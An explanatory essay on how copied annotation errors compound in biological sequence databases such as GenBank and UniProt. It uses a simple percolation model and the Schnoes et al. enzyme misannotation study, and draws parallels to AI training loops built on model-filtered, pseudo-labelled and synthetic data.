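# How Errors Compound When Models Curate and Generate Their Own Training Data: Evidence from Biological Databases

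## How databases and AI training sets come to reuse their own output

Biological sequence databases are public collections of DNA and protein sequences. Each record pairs a sequence with annotations, which are labels that give information such as the species it came from or a protein's job in the cell. Experts curated these databases by hand when they held a few hundred short sequences (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022, *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*). Software now does almost all of this work, mostly by copying labels from similar sequences that already have them. AI developers now assemble training data in a comparable way, using models to select documents, label examples and write some of the text that later models learn from. In both fields, the output of one round becomes input to the next, so a single error can reappear in records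 or models far removed from its source.

### One protein's path

Suppose a laboratory sequences the genome of a soil bacterium and finds a gene for a protein that nobody has studied. The laboratory sends the sequence to GenBank, the public DNA archive run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). According to NCBI's *GenBank Overview*, direct submissions like this one are GenBank's main source of new data, and GenBank exchanges records daily with its European and Japanese sister archives.

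Linking an unknown protein to its function by experiment usually takes years, according to *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The laboratory therefore uses software to name the protein. *DFAST* describes one such pipeline, which finds the genes in a bacterial genome and then searches for similar proteins whose functions it can transfer. *DDBJ update in 2024* reports that 98.5% of the annotated bacterial genomes the Japanese archive received in 2023 had gone through DFAST.

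A similarity search aligns the new protein with known ones and calculates the percentage of amino acids that match. Short stretches match by chance more easily, so shorter alignments need a higher percentage. Under the rule that Mahlich, Steinegger and colleagues fitted in *HFSP* (2018), two proteins count as having the same function if they match at about 43% of positions over 100 amino acids, or at 28.4% over more than 450. Copying a known protein's label to the new one because of such a match is called annotation transfer.

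The best match might be an enzyme that a biochemist tested and labelled EC 1.1.1.1. An EC (Enzyme Commission) number is a four-part code for the reaction an enzyme catalyses, with each part more specific than the last. The first part of 1.1.1.1 means that the enzyme is an oxidoreductase, which moves electrons from one molecule to another. The second means that the electrons come from a CH-OH group, the third that NAD+ or NADP+ accepts them, and the fourth that the enzyme is alcohol dehydrogenase. A dash, as in 1.1.1.-, leaves a part unspecified. L-lactate dehydrogenase (1.1.1.27) and D-lactate dehydrogenase (1.1.1.28), which act on mirror-image forms of the same acid, have numbers that differ only in the fourth part.

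Copying an EC number from a similar protein is much more reliable for the first three parts of the number than for the fourth. Mahlich and colleagues took 5,647 proteins from a well-supported reference set and gave each the EC number of its best match in the same set. The first three parts were correct for 96% of the proteins, and all four were correct for 83%. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers had fitted their rule on some of the same proteins.

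Evolution explains much of the gap. Genes duplicate, and the duplicates drift into new roles while their sequences stay alike; a change of a few amino acids can alter which molecule an enzyme acts on. Two mangrove enzymes in the *HFSP* study match at 93% of positions and still have different EC numbers, because one mainly makes a compound called germanicol and the other makes beta-amyrin. (The germanicol enzyme also makes some beta-amyrin, and Mahlich and colleagues think it should carry both labels. Some of the disagreement between similar proteins comes from how people assign the codes.)

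The soil bacterium's protein now has a copied EC number, and Goudey and colleagues describe how such a record usually spreads. The GenBank entry leads to a protein record in GenPept, a companion database, and another in TrEMBL, a large European collection. If the sequence is high quality, NCBI may re-annotate it for RefSeq, its reference collection. The protein may also help define a protein family, which other software then uses to recognise more members.

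A year later, a second laboratory submits a related sequence. Its best match is the soil bacterium's protein, so the software copies EC 1.1.1.1 again. This is transitive annotation, the transfer of a label from a record whose own label was already a copy or a prediction. A label's copy depth is the number of transfers between it and the experiment behind it, so the depth is one for the soil bacterium's protein and two for the new sequence. The second laboratory has followed normal practice. In a sample file that NCBI offers to submitters, one gene has its label because it resembles GenBank record JQ340893.1 and contains a known protein domain.

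This kind of copying occasionally leaves evidence in the records. Goudey and colleagues describe 99 protein records whose descriptions contained "Putaitve", a misspelling of "Putative". The proteins share features of structure and function, so it is far more likely that software spread one typo than that many people made the same one. Curators had corrected several of the early records, but in 2022 the misspelling was still in 83 GenBank records and 46 RefSeq records.

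### Labels with an experiment behind them, and labels without

UniProtKB, the main public source of protein labels, has two parts. Expert curators review the entries in Swiss-Prot, which held 573,661 entries in June 2025, according to *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites*. Automated systems annotate the entries in TrEMBL, which dates from 1996 and is several hundred times larger. UniProtKB uses tags called evidence codes to mark whether a statement comes from a published experiment, a transfer rule or an algorithm.

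Few entries trace back to an experiment of their own. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite estimates that anywhere from less than 0.5% to 15% of UniProtKB proteins are linked to experimental data, a range so wide that much must depend on what counts as a link. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact figure for 2017, when only about 7,000 of the 214,000 UniProt proteins with unique EC annotations (roughly 3%) had annotations based on experimental evidence.

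The 3% figure comes from the *HFSP* study, whose original count differs slightly from the later wording. Mahlich and colleagues looked only at proteins in Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProtKB, that had exactly one complete EC number. They kept the 7,022 that had both experimental evidence that the protein exists and an EC number in BRENDA, a database of enzymes. A crystal structure is enough to show that a protein exists but doesn't show what it catalyses, so the 3% may include proteins whose reaction nobody has tested. It may also leave out tested proteins that BRENDA lacked. The count excluded TrEMBL, the unreviewed part of UniProtKB, which held nearly 109 million proteins at the time.

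An inferred label is often correct, and it need not come at the end of a long chain of copies. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) explain in *UniProt* that one of the database's main rule systems sorts proteins into families and transfers experimentally verified annotations to the unstudied members, so the copy depth should stay at one. A label is a misannotation only if it assigns a function that the evidence contradicts or does not support. For example, databases assigned the enzyme encoded by the *E. coli* gene *allA* to EC 3.5.3.19, a reaction that releases ammonia. Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni (2013), in *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase*, presented biochemical evidence that the enzyme releases urea, which makes it EC 4.3.2.3. By then, the wrong reaction had also appeared in scientific papers.

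### Archives and knowledgebases

The kind of collection determines what happens after such a discovery. Pop and colleagues reserve the word "database" for archives, which preserve data as the depositor understood them at the time, and use "knowledgebase" for collections that curators keep up to date. Many collections fall between the two.

GenBank is an archive whose records belong to their submitters, and no third party can alter them, according to NCBI's *RefSeq Help* (2011). If the soil bacterium's EC number turns out to be wrong, only the original laboratory can correct the GenBank entry, and its members may have moved on. NCBI owns the RefSeq records, so its staff can update them. Swiss-Prot's staff can likewise update its records.

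Manual curation changes many protein names, but it takes a lot of time. BioCyc, a set of knowledgebases on individual organisms, starts from RefSeq's annotations, and its curators revise selected genomes against the published literature. In *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026) compared protein names before and after this work for ten bacteria. The curators had renamed 6,753 of 26,126 proteins. Many of the changes were stylistic, but the team estimated that an average of 13% of each genome's proteins received a name that conveyed something different about function. For example, "malonate permease" became the more cautious "putative transporter". The 13% includes proteins that previously had no function listed and gained one, so it is not an error rate. Each of these genomes took a curator between a month and a year, and public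 archives hold more than 100,000 bacterial genomes.

Corrections can also fail to reach the records that depend on them. Goudey and colleagues point out that an update usually passes automatically from a record to its direct descendants within the same family of databases. But when one record only supplied the label for another, often neither record documents the link. In that case, the second laboratory's protein would keep its EC number even if the first laboratory withdrew the original.

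### Three loops in AI training data

AI training sets can feed on model output in three ways, and each has a rough counterpart in biology.

In the first kind of loop, a model selects data. A developer with more web text than it can use may train a small model, called a model-based filter, to score pages, then keep the pages with high scores. The loop closes when a developer trains a new model on those pages and uses that model, or text it has written, to help build the next filter.

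The closest parallel in biology is choosing which records to keep in a reference collection. UniProt's software groups proteomes (the full protein sets of organisms) by similarity and picks a representative of each group. Bateman and colleagues add that a chosen proteome keeps its place unless a markedly better relative appears. These choices matter more after a recent pruning. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, counted about 200 million UniProtKB entries in January 2026, of which UniProt had marked 58.8 million for removal. With cuts from earlier years included, 62.5% of entries from eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives) stayed, compared with 22.6% of those from archaea, a less-studied group of microbes.

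UniProt selects for genome quality and low redundancy, and its earlier choices influence later ones mainly because it favors what it has already selected. A learned filter differs in that it can acquire broad preferences about documents from its training examples. In both cases, a bad selection adds no false statement to any record, and the only sign of the mistake is that something is missing.

The second loop, in which a model labels data, is the closest match to annotation transfer in databases. A developer trains a model on examples that people have labelled, uses it to label a far larger set, and trains the next model on the result. Predicted labels used as training targets are called pseudo-labels. Like transferred EC numbers, they extend a small amount of knowledge that is hard to obtain to a large amount of data that is easy to collect.

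A transferred EC number is a claim about one record. It was copied from a particular record, even if nobody noted which, and a biochemist can test it, as Percudani and colleagues did. A label from a trained model has no single source record because the model draws on many examples. A stray error among those examples may have no visible effect, but the model can learn an error that recurs in a pattern. In *GAC-BiT-CNN*, a 2026 study of a model that recognises one class of enzymes, only 5.7% of the positive examples in the training and test sets were reviewed Swiss-Prot entries. *GAC-BiT-CNN* treats random mislabelling as noise that generally lowers measured performance, but warns that systematic errors from annotation transfer could lead a model partly to reproduce the annotation pipelines. Such a model would look accurate on a test set with the same errors.

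Biology now has this kind of loop as well as the older kind. ProtNLM, a language model from Google, predicts a protein's description directly from its amino acids, so the names it produces have no parent record either. Bateman and colleagues report that by 2024 UniProt had used it to name more than 28 million proteins previously called "uncharacterized".

In the remaining loop, a model writes the data, which is called synthetic data. Developers add some of it to training sets deliberately, for instance where real examples are scarce, and collect some unknowingly from web pages that other people have filled with model output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes both routes and adds that the text may come from models several generations back. *Position* (2025) lists growing datasets of real and synthetic data among the common practices of leading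 AI laboratories. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that biases or private information in a model's training data can surface in what it generates.

Predicted protein structures are the best biological parallel. AlphaFold, a neural network, computes a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, and Pop and colleagues report that the Protein Data Bank's US site holds five times as many AlphaFold predictions as structures with experimental support. This parallel is also imperfect, because a predicted structure describes a real molecule, which researchers can crystallise to check the prediction. A generated essay usually has no such counterpart. Readers can check its facts, but they have no true version to compare it with when judging its other qualities, or when judging whether a thousand such essays are more alike than a thousand human ones would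 be.

### The comparison in Pop and colleagues

Inference software both reads biological databases and adds to them, which Pop and his 21 co-authors, all Fellows of the International Society for Computational Biology, call a "self-feeding loop". They compare transitive annotation to model collapse, the decline that some experiments find when models train repeatedly on generated data. They think generative AI makes the old problem in databases more pressing because it can produce large volumes of data that look experimental. They know of no tool that can identify such data, so the databases have to rely on submitters to declare where their data came from.

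Their article is a perspective and reports no new measurements. They write that transitive annotation is likely common "in our opinion." They also say that researchers have not explored whether anything like model collapse occurs in the classification tasks of computational biology.

Pop and colleagues also concede that the practical harm appears to have been limited. Biologists have worried about copied errors since at least 1998, and the databases have supported a great many discoveries in the meantime. Anyone using biology as a warning for AI has to account for this. Pop and colleagues suggest that errors may cancel out or disappear in the volume of data, or that careful analysis and follow-up experiments may catch them.

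These reasons would not protect everyone equally. Cancellation and volume help a researcher who averages over a million proteins, and perhaps a model that trains on them, provided that the errors are not all in the same direction. They don't help someone who looks up a single enzyme and designs an experiment around its label. Follow-up experiments do help that person, but Pop and colleagues note that they are paid for from scarce research funds. The concession is also not a measurement of harm. The same article says that few people have tried to quantify database errors systematically, and if the errors are mostly uncounted, so is the harm from them. The article cites misannotation of up to 80% in some of the enzyme superfamilies where someone did quantify the errors.

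## How copied errors compound: a worked model

Few people have counted the errors in sequence databases, but in 2002 Walter Gilks and colleagues published a calculation in the journal *Bioinformatics* of how errors would build up in a database that grows by copying. They called the spread of wrong labels from record to record percolation, and modelled it as a random process that takes place as the database grows. Benjamin Audit, a co-author, writes on his website that the spread of wrong annotations "leads to a systematic deterioration of database quality". The deterioration is systematic because it comes from the repeated copying itself, and would happen even if everyone worked carefully.

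*Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) then applied the theory to databases arranged in levels and drew conclusions about the quality of each level. UniProtKB has roughly this structure, with a reviewed part and an automatically annotated part.

A much simpler model than the one in those two papers can show where the decline comes from. It uses round numbers for illustration.

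### A chain of copies

*Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (Levy, Ouzounis and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes two ways a transferred label can be wrong. The matched protein may have a different function from the new one, or the matched protein's label may already have been wrong.

A seed is a label based directly on an experiment. Let e be the chance that a seed is wrong, and let c be the chance that copying a correct label to the next protein produces a wrong one. Assume c is the same for every copy, errors occur independently, and copying a wrong label never produces a correct one.

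A seed is right with probability 1 − e. Its first copy is right only if the seed was right and the copying step added no error, which has probability (1 − e)(1 − c). Every further copy multiplies this by another 1 − c. A label at copy depth k is therefore wrong with probability

1 − (1 − e)(1 − c)^k

Suppose e is 2% and c is 5%. Then 7% of labels are wrong one copy from the experiment, 12% at two copies and 24% at five. By the fourteenth copy, more than half are wrong. Whoever makes the fifth copy is as accurate as whoever made the first, but starts with more wrong labels.

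### A growing database

A real database holds labels of many depths at once. Suppose it starts with n0 seeds, and each new record copies its label from an existing record picked at random. Let A be the expected share of correct labels when there are n records. The new record is correct with probability (1 − c)A, so it is always a little worse than the average. The expected number of correct labels rises from nA to nA + (1 − c)A, and dividing by the new total of n + 1 gives

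new A = A × (1 − c/(n + 1))

Each addition thus cuts the correct share by a fraction c/(n + 1), which shrinks as the database grows. To get from n0 records to n, multiply all these factors together. When c/(n + 1) is small, the factor 1 − c/(n + 1) is close to exp(−c/(n + 1)), so the product is close to exp(−cS), where S is the sum 1/(n0 + 1) + 1/(n0 + 2) + ... + 1/n. That sum is close to the natural logarithm of n/n0. The seeds started with a correct share of 1 − e, so

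A ≈ (1 − e)(n/n0)^(−c)

If the database grows a hundredfold, the fraction of correct labels is 0.98 × 100^(−0.05) = 0.778, so 22% are wrong. This is close to the figure for a chain of five because the average copy depth is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, about 4.6.

The share of errors rises slowly relative to database size, reaching 13% after tenfold growth, 22% after a hundredfold and 31% after a thousandfold. The rise looks faster over time. If a database doubles at regular intervals, the correct share decays exponentially, losing about 3.4% of what remains with each doubling. *Clustering the annotation space of proteins* (Kunin and Ouzounis, 2005) cites an analysis suggesting that errors may propagate at an exponential rate as databases grow, and the simple model shows one way this could happen.

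### How large c might be

The 5% is a guess, and the model's result depends heavily on it. Levy and colleagues gave each of 28,088 enzymes the EC number of its best match among the others. Only 126 labels (0.45%) were wrong. The test was easy because every enzyme had a single function and belonged to a well-populated class. It also counted a label as right if it agreed with the one already in the database, and some of those database labels presumably came from similarity searches. In a similar test by Mahlich and colleagues, which used a better-supported reference set, 17% of the labels were wrong.

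With e still at 2%, the model gives these shares of wrong labels:

| New error per copy (c) | One copy deep | Five copies deep | Average after hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% (Levy and colleagues) | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% (illustration) | 7% | 24% | 22% |
| 17% (Mahlich and colleagues) | 19% | 61% | 55% |

So the same copying habits can produce a mild nuisance or a database that is mostly wrong. Using a single value of c is also a simplification. Levy and colleagues built a second method that attached a probability to each label it assigned. It gave 91% of the enzymes the highest probability, and only 0.2% of those labels were wrong. In the groups with lower probabilities, between 5% and 24% of the labels were wrong, and these groups contained 240 of the method's 293 errors. Software that left those enzymes unlabelled would have a far lower c, but it would label fewer enzymes.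 According to Goudey and colleagues, annotation software often computes a confidence score, but databases rarely store it, so anyone who later copies the label cannot take the score into account.

c is hard to infer from an observed error rate because the rate also depends on how many times labels have been copied. *Powers and Pitfalls in Sequence Analysis* gives 8% as the lower limit of errors in the functional annotation of large sequencing projects, citing a 1999 paper by Brenner. If 2% of seeds are wrong, an overall rate of 8% fits either a c of about 6% with every label one copy deep or a c of about 1.3% with every label five copies deep. These two databases would need different remedies, but a curator could not tell which one they had from the error rate alone.

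### Copying only from the seeds

One remedy is to forbid long chains of copies. *Functional Classification Using Phylogenomic Inference* argues that people should transfer annotations only when solid experimental support exists. Under this rule, every copy in the model has a depth of one, and the error rate among copies stays at 7% however large the database becomes.

A partial version of the rule also helps. If half of all new records copy a seed and the other half copy any record at random, the error rate stops rising at about 11%. Dividing the database into levels can also limit error. If a reviewed level copies only from seeds and an automatic level copies only from the reviewed one, their error rates are 7% and 12%, and neither rises as the database grows. This protection disappears if curators start copying labels from the automatic level into the reviewed one.

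But seeds are scarce. For many proteins the nearest one is a distant relative, which makes copying riskier. *Quantitative sequence-function relationships in proteins based on gene ontology* finds that functions diverge more once sequence similarity falls below about 50%, with large differences between protein families.

Goudey and colleagues measured how closely 10.6 million bacterial proteins with EC numbers resemble the seeds, a set of 11,400 experimentally validated records. They compared each protein with the seeds that had the same EC number. For 19% of the proteins, about two million, even the closest seed matched at fewer than 35% of positions.

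Suppose c is 20% for copying over such a distance. The error from seed-only copying is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.80, or about 22%, which is no better than copying at random in the database that grew a hundredfold.

Copying a label through a chain of short steps is no safer than copying it directly from the seed. If software copies a label word for word from a seed to protein A, from A to B and from B to a new protein, the new protein ends up with the seed's label, just as it would with a direct copy. Either way, the label is right only if the new protein does what the seed does. With a direct copy, however, the software can measure the full distance between the two. If that distance is too great, it can leave the new protein unlabelled or assign only the first three parts of the EC number. In a chain, every step may pass the similarity test even though the seed and the new protein would fail it if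 compared directly.

More seeds would shorten the distances, and some may already exist. *Functional Classification Using Phylogenomic Inference* suggests that researchers have tested many more proteins than the databases show, partly because papers often don't use standard sequence identifiers.

### Lucky corrections and deliberate repairs

The assumption that wrong labels stay wrong is too pessimistic, because a label that is wrong for protein A may happen to be right for a protein B that copies it. This makes little difference in short chains. If 1% of copies of a wrong label turn out right by accident, the error after five copies is 23.6% instead of 24.2%. These accidental corrections matter only in very long chains, where they keep the share of correct labels from falling to zero.

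Curators also repair records deliberately. In the database that copies at random, each new record's chance of being correct is cA below the current share of correct records, so repairs have to make up that difference. Keeping 90% of records correct when c is 5% takes 45 successful repairs for every 1,000 new records, or 450,000 a year for a database that adds ten million records annually.

Which records the curators repair matters a great deal. Under random copying, an error that enters when the database has 1,000 records will on average account for 100 wrong records by the time it has 100,000, while an error that enters at 50,000 records will account for two. Repairing an early error could therefore fix a hundred records, but only if the correction reaches all the copies.

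### Errors that come in families

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. It has little effect on the expected share of wrong labels, but it affects almost everything else about them.

Suppose a database has 100,000 records, divided into 100 protein families of 1,000 members each. If each label independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, there will be about 2,000 errors, almost certainly between 1,800 and 2,200, spread across all the families. If each family instead copies its label from a single seed, each seed independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, and copying adds no new errors, the expected number is still 2,000. But there is a 13% chance that no record is wrong, and a 5% chance that 5,000 or more are. The errors are now correlated, because if one record is wrong, every other record in its family is wrong too.

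Comparing an entry's label with those of its relatives works well on independent errors, because a wrong label stands out among hundreds of right ones. Goudey and colleagues note that methods of this kind typically look for outliers that make up a small fraction of their neighbourhood, in one case as little as 1%. Such a method would pass a family that is wrong throughout, because its labels all match, and if one member had the right label, that member would be the outlier. Pop and colleagues raised the possibility that errors cancel out, but this is less likely when the errors are correlated.

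Real databases seem closer to the correlated case. Kunin and Ouzounis warn that an early mistake can leave an entire family mislabelled, and they describe a smaller case from Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProtKB. A worm protein of only 96 amino acids had the label "subunit H" of a proton pump called V-ATPase. Genuine H subunits have more than 400 amino acids, and the worm already had two such subunits. The related cow and human proteins also had the wrong name, although the literature had first described the cow protein as a different subunit, M9.2.

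Kunin and Ouzounis found the mistake by grouping proteins according to the wording of their labels and checking whether the sequences in each group resembled one another. Comparing the protein only with its close relatives would not have revealed the mistake, because they had the same wrong name. Overall, though, they found Swiss-Prot's annotations "very consistent and robust".

Copying is also far more uneven than it would be if sources were chosen at random. *On Patterns and Re-Use in Bioinformatics Databases* (2017) cites earlier work by Bell and colleagues in which one sentence appeared more than seven million times in TrEMBL, the automatic part of UniProtKB. The most common sentence in Swiss-Prot appeared more than 91,000 times. According to the paper, identical sentences probably share a history. Such common sentences may be harmless boilerplate, but a mistake in a heavily used source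 would spread just as widely.

### Wrong records and harm

All these percentages count records, and a wrong record may do no damage. For example, *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* grouped the 99 proteins affected by the misspelling "Putaitve" by sequence similarity and found that 62 of them fell into eight families. The typo had spread and clustered as a serious error would, but it misled nobody about what any protein does.

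Many functional errors are partial. *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases*, commenting on a study of 37 enzyme families, notes that most of the misannotations confused one enzyme family or superfamily with another but got the protein's fold and overall function right. Such a label may still be good enough for counting a bacterium's oxidoreductases, but not for an experiment on one enzyme. The paper also warns that some assigned functions are far from the real ones.

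Harm also depends on which records people use. Suppose that 90% of lookups go to well-studied proteins one copy away from an experiment, and 10% go to obscure ones five copies away. With e at 2% and c at 5%, about 9% of lookups return a wrong label, even if 22% of all labels in the database are wrong. A researcher who works only on obscure proteins gets a wrong label 24% of the time. For an AI model that trains on every record equally, 22% of the training labels are wrong, and if every label in a protein family is wrong, the model has no correct examples from that family.

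## Enzyme databases: error rates in 37 families

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) checked the labels on 7,255 protein records from four databases against what biochemists had established about 37 families of enzymes. For ten of the families, more than 80% of the labels in at least one database were wrong.

Earlier estimates had mostly been lower, partly because of how researchers made them. Brenner's 1999 estimate of 8% was the rate at which three annotations of one small bacterial genome, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, disagreed. Caspi and colleagues point out that this method can't detect an error that all three annotations share. Groups that search the same databases with similar software may well make the same mistakes, so the 8% is a lower limit.

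Devos and Valencia published a wider estimate in 2001, after comparing the labels of similar proteins in *M. genitalium* and two other microbes. Later papers quote their range differently. *ENZYMAP* gives it as 4% to 40% for *M. genitalium* and 4% to 34% for the other two genomes, while Schnoes and colleagues put the top figure at 37% and Caspi and colleagues put it at 30%. The error rate depends heavily on how precisely a label has to describe the protein's function. For example, a label with the right type of reaction but the wrong molecule counts as an error only under a strict definition.

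### The gold standard and the four tests

Schnoes and colleagues checked the labels against 37 families from the Structure–Function Linkage Database, a hand-curated collection that two of them had helped build, rather than comparing the labels with one another.

In this collection, a family is a set of related enzymes that catalyse the same reaction by the same mechanism. A superfamily is a set of related families that share some chemistry but catalyse different overall reactions. *A gold standard set of mechanistically diverse enzyme superfamilies* (Brown, Gerlt and colleagues, 2006) gives the enolase superfamily as an example. All its members remove a proton from a carbon atom next to an acid group, but the complete reaction varies by family. *The Structure–Function Linkage Database* describes the members of such superfamilies as proteins that "look alike", which makes them easy to misannotate.

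The 37 families came from six superfamilies. For every family, experiments had identified the amino acids that carry out the reaction, and all but two families had at least one crystal structure.

Schnoes and colleagues downloaded the databases in February 2006 and searched for records whose labels named one of the 37 functions. They excluded incomplete sequences and records with vague labels, such as those containing "family", "-like" or "homolog". They ignored "putative", "probable" and similar qualifiers because these have no fixed meaning, so a "putative mandelate racemase" counted as a mandelate racemase. Someone who considers "putative" an adequate warning of uncertainty would count fewer errors.

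Each sequence then had to pass four tests that use profile hidden Markov models. These models are statistical summaries of groups of aligned sequences, and each one scores how well a new sequence fits its group.

1. The sequence matches the profile of the right superfamily.
2. It matches the profile of the specific family named in its label.
3. It has the amino acids that the family's reaction requires. The researchers checked apparent failures by hand and accepted substitutions that might still work.
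4. Its score against the family profile reaches the "trusted cutoff", the lowest score of any known member of that family.

A label counted as a misannotation if its sequence failed any of these tests. The tests covered only sequences that already had one of the 37 labels, so they couldn't detect family members the databases had left unlabelled.

### Error rates by database and family

Automated methods produced most of the labels in three of the databases: TrEMBL, NR (NCBI's large "non-redundant" protein collection) and KEGG (a database of metabolic pathways). The fourth was Swiss-Prot. Schnoes and colleagues summarise the average error rates in the three automated databases as 5% to 63%, depending on the superfamily, although the terpene cyclases in KEGG fell slightly below that range. The averages for three of the superfamilies were:

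| Superfamily | NR | TrEMBL | KEGG | Swiss-Prot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% | 4% |
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% | about 0% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% | about 0% |

The haloacid dehalogenases had the highest error rates, with averages of over 60% in the automated databases. The two remaining superfamilies, the amidohydrolases and the vicinal oxygen chelate enzymes, fell between the enolases and the haloacid dehalogenases.

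Individual families varied even more. Within the enolase superfamily, NR had no wrong labels for fuconate dehydratase, but 90% of its labels for mandelate racemase were wrong. No superfamily average reached 80%, so the figure of up to 80% that Pop and colleagues give for some superfamilies applies instead to individual families like mandelate racemase.

Schnoes and colleagues tested whether a family's sequence diversity, its size, or the size of its superfamily predicted its error rate, and none did. Someone who wants to know the error rate for another family therefore probably has to measure it.

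The three automated databases usually had similar error rates for the same family. For 4-hydroxyphenylpyruvate dioxygenase, for example, the rates were 18%, 17% and 14%. The databases share many identical sequences with identical labels, so their similar rates don't independently confirm each other and are closer to a single measurement of a common pool of records.

Swiss-Prot did far better overall. The researchers judged 1,155 records in the two databases to be wrong, 1,112 in NR and 43 in Swiss-Prot. Swiss-Prot's error rate was low for most families but quite high for a few, and for terpene cyclases it was close to the rates in NR and KEGG.

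Review did not always catch errors already exposed in the literature. Both NR and Swiss-Prot labeled a soybean protein as glyoxalase I. A paper from 2000 had reported that this protein was actually a glutathione transferase and had identified another soybean gene as the real glyoxalase I.

### Labels that are too specific

About 85% of the errors in NR were overpredictions, labels that gave a more specific function than the evidence supported. Ouzounis and Karp (2002), in *The past, present and future of genome-wide re-annotation*, rank overprediction as the second-worst kind of annotation error, after labels with no supporting evidence.

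The overpredicted sequences belonged to the right superfamily but failed test 2 or test 4, either because they didn't match the named family at all or because they matched it too weakly. The other 15% of errors were sequences that came from outside the superfamily or lacked a necessary amino acid. One of these was labeled *o*-succinylbenzoate synthase but had a histidine where that enzyme needs a lysine to drive the reaction. It probably has a function that nobody has identified yet.

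One example of overprediction is a record in NR labeled "mandelate racemase". Mandelate racemase converts one mirror-image form of mandelic acid into the other. The sequence in this record doesn't match the mandelate racemase profile, but it scores above the trusted cutoff for fuconate dehydratase, which removes water from a sugar acid. It also has all the amino acids that fuconate dehydratase needs. Schnoes and colleagues predict that the protein is a fuconate dehydratase.

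Mandelate racemase and fuconate dehydratase both belong to the enolase superfamily, so a similarity search could easily link them. If the best labelled match for a new fuconate dehydratase is a mandelate racemase, software that copies the whole label will assign the right superfamily but the wrong reaction, whereas a label giving only the superfamily would be correct.

A broad label can look specific. Pfam, a database of protein domains, has two domain families called "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme". According to Brown and colleagues, these include enzymes that catalyse at least seven different reactions. Some NR, TrEMBL and KEGG records used the name with no mention of Pfam or domains, so it looked like the name of a single enzyme that catalyses both reactions, which no enzyme in the superfamily does. Schnoes and colleagues left these records out of their error counts because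 the four tests weren't designed for them.

Software can also make a cautious label too specific. *ENZYMAP* cites a study that found software treating the dash in a partial EC number as if it covered every possibility. *ENZYMAP* reports that 58 of the 135 *E. coli* genes with partial EC numbers in KEGG were assigned to the wrong reactions.

Schnoes and colleagues recommend labelling a protein only as specifically as the evidence allows. This would have avoided most of the errors they found, but many more proteins would have had only a general label, which is less useful to someone trying to work out what a microbe can do. The KEGG example suggests that a general label prevents errors only if the software that later uses it doesn't make it more specific.

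Overpredictions are also unlikely to cancel out in a large dataset, because they all err in the same direction. A model trained on NR's mandelate racemase labels would have had nine wrong examples for every right one. Most of the wrong examples would probably have been other members of the same superfamily, so the model could have learned to label any member of the superfamily as mandelate racemase.

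### Evidence of copying

Eleven other records in NR closely resemble the mislabelled fuconate dehydratase, and all of them are also labelled "mandelate racemase". The resemblance is so strong that the expected number of equally good matches by chance is 10^−150 or less. Schnoes and colleagues think this is likely a case of error propagation, in which one wrong label spread to the rest.

The pattern fits copying but doesn't prove it. NR did not record how submitters chose their labels, so nobody can trace the order in which the twelve records got theirs. Several laboratories could have compared their proteins with the same genuine mandelate racemase and made the same mistake independently. Software could also have shortened the Pfam name in several records. Either could produce twelve matching errors without any label being copied from another record.

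An unusual mistake can be easier to trace, as the misspelling "Putaitve" was. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* describes another case, in which a fungal record released in May 2010 joined Nup75, a component of the pores in the cell nucleus, to an unrelated enzyme called aconitase. Software probably made this error while assembling the genome from short fragments. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four records of ordinary Nup75 proteins from other fungi appeared with the label "aconitase". None of these proteins resembles an aconitase, so the label probably came from the faulty record.

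Schnoes and colleagues also examined how the errors appeared over time, using a network of similar sequences displayed year by year from 1993 to 2005. Single proteins with wrong labels in the early years often later gained similar neighbours with the same wrong labels. They describe error propagation as "a possible interpretation" of this pattern.

New records became less accurate over the same period. Almost none of the sequences deposited in NR in 1993 had wrong labels, compared with about 40% of those deposited in 2005. These figures cover only each year's new deposits in the 37 families, so the share of wrong labels among all the records in 2005 was lower than 40%.

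The percolation model would predict a rise like this, but a change in who was submitting sequences could also produce one. In the early 1990s, laboratories often sequenced genes because they were already studying the proteins. Large sequencing projects later deposited thousands of genes that nobody had studied, so more labels depended on software. The error rate among new records could then rise even if every label came directly from an experimentally tested protein.

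Under the simple model from the previous section, a 40% error rate can have very different explanations. Suppose 2% of seeds are wrong. If every new label is copied from a seed, errors don't compound, and 40% of new labels will be wrong when 39% of transfers introduce an error. If labels are instead copied from records picked at random, errors do compound, and a transfer error rate of 17% is enough once the database has grown sixfold.

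After downloading the databases, Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random sample of 111 of the NR records they had judged wrong. Of these, 107 (96%) still had the same functional label, so others could still copy the error. Three had been corrected, and one no longer listed a function. The researchers had not yet published their results, so this measures how often corrections happened without prompting from them.

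### Checks on the method

Schnoes and colleagues inferred most of the errors from sequences, so some of their judgements could be wrong. They searched the literature for experiments that contradicted these judgements and found contradictions for only six of the 1,155 records they had judged wrong in NR and Swiss-Prot. This is weaker support than it sounds, because nobody had tested most proteins in the databases, and the search could not reveal a mistaken judgement about an untested protein.

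A blind test gives better evidence. After the main analysis, other researchers published experiments on 27 proteins from 12 of the families. Schnoes and colleagues classified these proteins without knowing the results and got 26 right. With so few proteins, their true accuracy could plausibly be as low as about 81%. Even at that accuracy, a large share of the labels in the worst families would be wrong.

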